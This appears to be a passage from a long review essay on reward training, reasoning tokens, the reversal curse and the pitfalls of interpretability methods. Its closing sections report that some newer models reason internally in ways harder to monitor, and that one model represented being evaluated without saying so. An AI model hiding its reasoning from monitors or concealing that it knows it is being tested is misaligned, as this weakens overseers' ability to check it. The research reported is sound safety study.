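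*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between a base model having the individual skills a problem requires and having some chance of producing a complete solution. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models had learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, but had never seen them combined. Reward training taught them to compute $f(g(x))$. In Qu's own experiments, however, small models that had mastered every skill failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combination was enough for reward training to begin improving them.

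Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they selected 10 problems that the model first solved after a little more than 32 attempts and 10 that it failed to solve in 256. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then resumed training it with rewards. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reward training.

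Reward training also seems better at teaching a model to choose between methods than to invent them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles forwards from the first number, backwards from the result, or either way at random. Working forwards suits puzzles that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for the starting number. After reward training on longer puzzles, models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. Models that knew both learned which to use and got at least 95% right. No new method appeared. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that reward training left accuracy near zero on most mathematics problems that needed a new strategy.

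Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long reasoning. When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within the limit. With higher limits, most of the gain came from more often solving problems that the starting model sometimes solved. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved in eight attempts, and 3.5% of these successes held up.

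*AuXSpec* (2026) describes a clear exception, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for computer programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the reward-trained version solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing as attempts increased, but it was far too large to be due to chance. A possible explanation is that pretraining text contains fewer formal specifications than competition problems, which would leave more for reward training to add.

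These studies suggest that models learn most of the component skills through next-token prediction, and that reward training makes those skills reliable and sometimes combines them into solutions the base model couldn't reach. None of the studies covers the systems that produced the new proofs, and reward training may contribute more in those systems.

### What rewards change inside a model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how reward training changed a model's activations. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its checkpoints from reward training, so that each feature meant the same thing across checkpoints. The features that grew stronger were mostly about layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around formulas.

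The researchers then added these features to the base model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as after reward training. When they scored answers regardless of format, accuracy changed much less. Most of the early improvement therefore came from presenting answers in a format the checking program could read.

Longer training had a larger effect, and after a further 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30% to 41%. The model also needed a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning, since removing them greatly reduced its accuracy. Adding the same features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain, perhaps because reasoning requires them to change from step to step, while the added features stayed constant. These results come from small models, and they fit Yang's finding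 that a model's reliability grows more than the range of problems it can solve.

### How writing adds computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before it outputs a token. Writing out its reasoning removes much of that limit. In one puzzle from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the model must start with 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4, taking the remainder after division by 11 at each step. To answer immediately, it has to do all three operations in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes the intermediate results, 10 and 9, it can read the 9 from its own text and only has to multiply by 4 and take the remainder, which gives 3.

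If a model has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of layers, each using the result of the one before, grows from $L$ to about

$$(n+1)\,L.$$

A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs through about 96,000 layers in sequence. Only the chosen token returns from the last layer to the first, and with GPT-2's vocabulary it carries less than 16 bits. The text therefore passes on little information at each step, but every later pass can consult all of it. The model can also try an approach, find a mistake and start again, which goes well beyond planning a single rhyme within one pass.

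This extra computation comes from running the same network many times, not from next-token prediction or rewards. But both kinds of training affect what the network writes. Yue and colleagues found that base models already produced long solutions in which they reconsidered earlier steps, so at least some of this behavior came from pretraining. Reward training then adjusts how the model uses it. In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang found that reward training halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each solution. The model finished more often, but its finished answers were no more reliable.

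### Errors that depend on the probability of the answer

If next-token prediction shaped these systems, their mistakes may show its influence. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but the models of the time were more accurate when the decoded message was a likely sentence.

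In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI model trained with rewards to reason in writing. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It also tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

The o1 model was less affected by how common the task was. It could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, although acronyms normally use first letters. Task frequency still mattered on harder material. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 are common on the internet and shifts of 12 are rare, and o1 did worse with 12 when the message was also unlikely.

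These errors look like a result of next-token prediction, but they are poor evidence that the model was only guessing plausible sentences. A guesser would almost never produce an unlikely message letter for letter, and o1 did so nearly half the time. A decoder that sometimes misreads a letter can improve its average accuracy by favouring likely text, though it then makes more mistakes on unlikely text, which would explain both figures. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) similarly finds signs of real reasoning alongside the effects of probability. The preview of o1 is now more than two years old, so its scores are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in current models.

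### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the problem extends beyond the word "is", and that swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid statement. A proper test therefore asks for the inverse relation. For example, a model might train on "Mira's piano teacher is Otto Lind" and then fail to say whom Otto Lind teaches.

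One simple explanation is the training objective. Gradient descent makes "Otto Lind" more likely after a mention of Mira's teacher, but the model doesn't have to predict "Mira" from "Otto Lind" in this sentence, because Mira's name comes first.

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reversal curse. One is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in using the text on both sides. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes another that keeps ordinary left-to-right prediction. Filling in hidden words is also token prediction, so the curse is not an unavoidable result of predicting tokens.

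However, the remedies may not give the model a more unified grasp of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models learned the reverse direction only when training explicitly made them predict the first name. Measurements of the models' activations suggested that the two directions were stored as separate entries. If so, a model can answer both questions correctly and still lack a single representation of how the two people are related. Understanding the state of the world requires that kind of connection.

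### Do current models think?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. The magazine also mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answers.

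That explanation can't apply to a proof that nobody knew. But Mitchell's claim is about how the systems work, which a proof doesn't show. Claude uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, a method no school teaches. This fits her view fairly well, although one calculation is a small sample.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models are better understood as a cultural and social technology than as intelligent agents. On this view, they resemble writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. This explains where a model's material comes from, such as the physics agents' memory of the literature. It explains less well how an agent corrects the experts who set the problem. Its defenders could reply that people still chose the problems and had already worked out the techniques, which is true of most of the physics calculations.

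Andy Masley takes the opposite side in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026). He argues that most thinking doesn't depend on consciousness, and he doesn't claim that AI systems have experiences. He compares the word "think" to "lift", which people apply to forklifts without implying that forklifts have muscles. He also notes that people who deny that AI can think often infer that it can't discover anything new. The recent proofs refute that inference, whether or not the process should be called thinking.

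In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) argues that language models prove at least one mechanism can choose sentences that are new and also fit the situation, and that researchers can take this mechanism apart and test it. He is replying to Noam Chomsky, who doubted that science would ever explain how people do this. Sripada thinks people and models likely share some principles, but accepts that explaining the models would not by itself explain people.

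Mitchell and Masley could both be right, because a mechanism can be unlike a human one and still perform the function of thinking. Mitchell and Sripada disagree about how much the mechanisms have in common. Solving more problems won't settle their disagreement, because two very different mechanisms can reach the same proof.

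## What can interpretability evidence not show?

Researchers need reliable knowledge of a model's mechanisms before they can compare them with a person's. Probes, interventions and circuit analyses can all give convincing results for the wrong reasons. Researchers have learned this partly by testing their methods on untrained networks, which should have no learned mechanisms to find.

### Readable information that nothing uses

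In a space with $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can usually split $d+1$ examples into any two groups. With activations of 4,096 numbers each, it could fit random yes-or-no labels on 4,097 examples. Testing the probe on new examples guards against this, but new examples of language often repeat words from the training examples. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that has memorised which vectors go with "dog" will label it correctly in new sentences.

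In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word a random label and kept that label the same wherever the word occurred. The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

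Suppose two probes both identify 97% of parts of speech, but one also learns 92% of the random labels and the other only 71%. The gaps, called selectivities, are 5 and 26 points, so the second probe's success is much stronger evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found roughly this contrast in ELMo, a 2018 language model, where probes with a hidden layer were about as accurate as linear ones on parts of speech but far better at memorising random labels. Control tasks measure what a probe can memorise, unlike Garg's floors, which measure what the input already reveals.

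Even a very selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues think it quite likely that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, some linear function will pick out a simple fact about the world that the rest of the network ignores. In most of the chess models, the rest of the network may have ignored the board state that the probe found.

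One way to test for use is to remove the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT in 2021. They fitted a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, then deleted the part of each activation $h$ that lay along the classifier's direction $w$, a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

"Amnesic Probing" tested whether BERT uses the properties that a probe can read from its internal representations. The paper trained a linear classifier to detect a property, such as part of speech, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated the process until no linear classifier did better than guessing. It then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words, compared with deleting the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

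Removal can make a property seem more important than it is, because it can also damage other information that shares the deleted directions. It can also hide a component's importance. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They found attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled those heads, other heads that had previously done little of this copying took over, so performance dropped only slightly. A researcher who saw only that small drop might have concluded that the disabled heads didn't matter.

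### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

An intervention can also work perfectly without finding the mechanism. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how in 2023 with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives a number $x$ and has to output the same number. It has three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first neuron contains the number but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. The third contains the number and passes it to the output.

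A researcher might suspect that the network stores $x$ along the direction in which the first two neurons increase together. To test this, she runs the network on 3 and replaces the activations' component along that direction with its value from a run on 7. The activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes $2\times2+3=7$, as her hypothesis predicts. The output would also match her prediction for any other pair of numbers, so repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake.

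The intervention works because the chosen direction includes both neurons, so the first neuron's difference between the two runs changes the second neuron, which affects the output. Replacing either neuron's value alone would leave the output at 3. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in a real language model, both in the two-name task and in factual recall.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition would also count some sensible explanations as illusions, and that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. It is therefore unclear how common the problem is in practice. The three-neuron network still shows that a successful intervention doesn't always identify what the network normally uses.

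The edit in that example also produces activations that no input could, since the second neuron is otherwise always zero. Training never corrects what a network does in such states, so its response may be an accident. The exaggerated Golden Gate Bridge feature raises the same concern.

But keeping every intervention within the normal range isn't a complete solution. On ordinary inputs, a network's world model and its output can agree just because both depend on the input. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether they still agree on activations that no input produces. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board into positions that no game can reach, the network predicted the legal moves for those positions. A network pushed into a meaningless state would be very unlikely to make such specific predictions.

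### Matching a network to any algorithm

Some researchers use interventions to argue that a network implements a particular algorithm. For the sentence about Juana and Kristi, an algorithm might first record whether the giver is named first or second, and then answer with the other name. Kristi is the giver, so the record is "second". If researchers replace it with the record from a sentence where the giver is named first, the algorithm answers "Kristi" instead of "Juana".

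To test the network, researchers look for a reversible map $\phi$ from its activations to a list of variables, one part of which plays the role of the record. They run the network on two sentences, apply $\phi$ to both sets of activations, swap that part, and convert the result back into activations with $\phi^{-1}$. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm.

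Researchers usually require $\phi$ to be linear, although nothing in the underlying theory, causal abstraction, demands it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without that restriction. They proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it:

- There are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, which is true of text.
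- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them. The map can then be built so that each swap produces activations that give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Such a map works like Blockhead's lookup table, so the match between the network and the algorithm is not evidence of how the network computes its answers.

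The experiments also included networks that couldn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map, itself a neural network, to match the name-choosing algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, when the models' parameters were still random, the algorithm matched models of every size with 100% accuracy. After training, it also matched the two smallest models, less accurately, although neither had learned to choose the right name.

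The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map it uses as an extreme form of overfitting. In their experiments, however, they tested the flexible maps on examples they hadn't used for fitting, so the maps did generalise to some extent. Those examples had the same format as the ones used for fitting, so it is unclear whether the maps would work on sentences with a different structure.

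The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but a flexible map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with its performance. A match was therefore evidence of what the model had learned in training only if the map was simple.

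Researchers can't simply require linear maps, because networks may store some information nonlinearly. In another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a small network compared the inputs within each of two pairs, then output whether the two comparisons gave the same result. With linear maps, these comparisons seemed much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in earlier ones, but the difference disappeared with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be allowed to be, a problem that researchers who used probes had never solved either.

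### Several explanations of one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks so small that they could list every candidate circuit and interpretation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are at least two ways to calculate it:

| Inputs | At least one | Both | "At least one" but not "both" | First only | Second only | "First only" or "second only" |
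|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two methods can always agree on the answer but use different intermediate values. A network with spare neurons could contain both sets of values, and a researcher who isolated either set would have a circuit that gives every answer correctly. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that each reproduced the same network's behaviour, circuits with more than one interpretation, and networks that matched more than one algorithm.

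Some researchers suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. That is reasonable for many practical purposes, but it helps less with claims about which method a model uses. Mitchell, for example, holds that AI works through non-human mechanisms, but a second explanation of the same circuit might look much more human. The more modest claim that the network calculates intermediate values instead of looking up answers could be true under every explanation that fits.

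### Features in an untrained network

Sparse autoencoders have also found apparent structure that did not come from training. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to transformers with random parameters. A language model described each feature, and an automated test measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. By this measure, the features from random transformers were about as interpretable as those from trained ones.

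One likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure. A transformer gives each word its own vector even before training, and its residual stream carries much of that vector forward. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "dog", and the description "the word dog" will predict that direction's activity very well.

The main objection is that the automated scores measure how easy a feature is to describe, not how abstract it is. Features from a random transformer tend to respond to particular tokens, while some features from trained models respond to the same idea in many forms. We would not expect a random network to connect pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge with its name in several languages, as Claude's bridge feature does. The objection supports that feature well, but it also implies that a feature with a clear label and no other evidence may reflect only the text.

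Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue more broadly in *Reify This* that interpretability rests on reification, which means treating abstractions and statistical artefacts as concrete things. Heap and colleagues' result shows how that could happen. The argument has less force against the experiment on state capitals. Swapping Claude's Texas features for California ones made the model name California's capital, which would be hard to explain if the Texas features were only a statistical artefact.

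### How much researchers can explain

Even valid methods explain only part of what large models do. Lindsey and colleagues found that circuit tracing gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of their prompts. They chose those prompts themselves, so the share could be lower in ordinary use.

The parts of a model that interpretability methods miss can matter more than averages suggest. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), a series of forum posts, estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. They became about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The loss might rise by only half a unit, but a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An autoencoder could miss half of a model's features,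 or even 90% of them, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Autoencoders have changed since then, so the figures are mainly useful as a warning about how to read small differences in loss.

A complete list of active features would still be too long to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In one example, a small model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features at individual tokens mostly concerned numerical reasoning, while an autoencoder trained on activations averaged over a whole turn found features for wrong answers to number puzzles.

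The averages lost other information. Using single-token features, a judging model correctly identified a turn from among ten 95% of the time, but only 74% of the time using whole-turn features. Yet it preferred the whole-turn features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the scale at which they look.

Cammarata is much more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire in October 2026. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they believe that networks squeeze unrelated features into the same neurons. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks researchers misread it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that the neuron responds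 to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

Others disagree sharply. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. The two estimates measure different things. A person could describe what each neuron responds to and still not know how millions of neurons work together to produce an answer. The InceptionV1 result is weak evidence about reasoning in a language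 model because InceptionV1 is an image network.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on safety research that should be useful immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

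The change also reflects new needs. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their work internally, people who read only the text will miss more of it. Anthropic also needs to investigate real cases of unwanted behaviour, which often means finding out what influenced a model when it acted. Researchers can do this without a complete theory of the model.

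The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, which uses two copies of the language model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

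This training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, so they can contain false details that help with the reconstruction or don't harm it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

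Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools also provide limited evidence about mechanism. A tool might describe the model as thinking about Texas, but unlike an experiment that swaps states, the description doesn't show how the model gets from Texas to Austin.

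### Does neuroscience have the same problem?

Incomplete understanding is normal in neuroscience. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, points out that researchers have had a full wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s and still disagree about what the circuits do. Nobody concludes that the worm has no mechanism for finding food. Similarly, the gaps in circuit tracing are not evidence that the model relies on surface statistics for the three-quarters of prompts that remain unexplained.

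The comparison counters that mistake about language models, but it isn't evidence in their favor. People already have strong evidence that brains do more than store common sequences, so a neuroscientist's failure to explain a particular memory doesn't put that in doubt. Internal evidence is supposed to help establish the same thing about language models. Limited access is also a weaker excuse for failing to explain a language model, because researchers can record every activation, rerun the same input as often as they like and change any number in the model. They can't do any of this with a human brain.

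A 2017 study from neuroscience also shows how these methods can mislead. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard techniques from brain research to a simulated microprocessor from an early games console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some that were essential for starting *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games they tested. These transistors perform basic operations that the other games don't happen to need in the same way, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are specifically for *Donkey Kong*. The mistake is easy to see because engineers know exactly how the chip works, but nobody has an original design for a language model to compare with a circuit.

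### What would be stronger evidence

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding in advance which property to look for and how simple the map must be. Someone who tries dozens of descriptions and reports the best one has in effect used a much more complicated map than the result shows. Researchers can still learn from failed attempts. Nanda and colleagues arrived at "mine" and "theirs" only after linear probes for black and white had done badly, but they then tested the new description with interventions that could have failed.

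The same search should also find much less in an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues found much less there with linear maps, but not with flexible ones. A second trained network can be an even better control if its training data lack only the pattern being studied. Jerpelea's control network, trained on text where the hidden directions changed at random, scored nearly as well as the main model. Little of the main model's score therefore came from learning the order of the directions, which an untrained network could not have shown.

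A correct account of a mechanism should also predict behaviour that the researchers haven't yet seen, including mistakes. If Claude adds with one path for the approximate size and another for the last digit, disrupting the first should often give answers that end in the right digit but are off by a multiple of ten, and disrupting the second should give answers that are close but end in the wrong digit. An account in which Claude carries digits between columns would predict a different pattern. The "visual illusions" that disrupted Claude's character count are evidence of this kind.

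Agreement between methods is most convincing when they have different weaknesses. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and linear maps all look for directions in activation space, so all three could miss information stored in another form. Behavioural tests don't assume that information is stored as directions, but they have trouble separating what a model represents from how well it uses it. The two approaches initially gave conflicting results about the taxi model's map, and Beckmann and colleagues found the cause of the model's wrong turns by investigating the conflict.
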